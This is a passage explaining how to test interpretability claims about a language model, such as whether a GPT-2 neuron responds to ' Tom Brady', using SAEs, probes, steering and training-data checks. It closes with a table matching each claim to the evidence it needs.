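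Researchers can also use one method to suggest what to look for and another to test it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts the researcher could not have specified beforehand, and that simpler tools often work better when the concept is already known. They cite an evaluation on 113 classification tasks in which classifiers using SAE features did not outperform classifiers using the model's own activations. The GPT-2 work divided the methods similarly, using SAE studies to suggest what to look for.

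The tests a researcher needs depend on what they want to claim about an item. If the filter lists " Tom Brady", that is a reason to think that one neuron responds to the name. Running the name through GPT-2 in several sentences, alongside invented names, can establish whether it does. To test whether the rest of the model depends on the neuron, the researcher can change its activation and compare the effect with that of changing a similar neuron. If the claim is about ordinary use, the changed activation should stay within the range that real text produces.

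Showing that the model knows facts about Tom Brady takes separate evidence. Questions should ask for details that the name alone does not suggest, and an outside source has to confirm the answers. Claims about where the knowledge came from are the hardest to support. Finding " Tom Brady" in a training document shows only that the model could have learned the name there, since thousands of other documents may contain it.

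| Claim | Evidence it needs | Method that can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The model responds to X as familiar | A stronger internal signal for X than for similar unfamiliar items, in several contexts | Forward passes with a neuron, probe or SAE feature; weights or a corpus can suggest X |
| The model uses its recognition of X | A change in the output when the signal changes, larger than for a comparable signal | Steering or removing the signal while the model runs |
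| The model can state facts about X | Correct answers to several wordings, beyond what X's name would allow it to guess | Direct questioning, with an outside source to check the answers |
| The model learned X from this text | X in the training data, and a difference between models or checkpoints trained with and without that text | An open training corpus with saved checkpoints, or a second model trained without the text |
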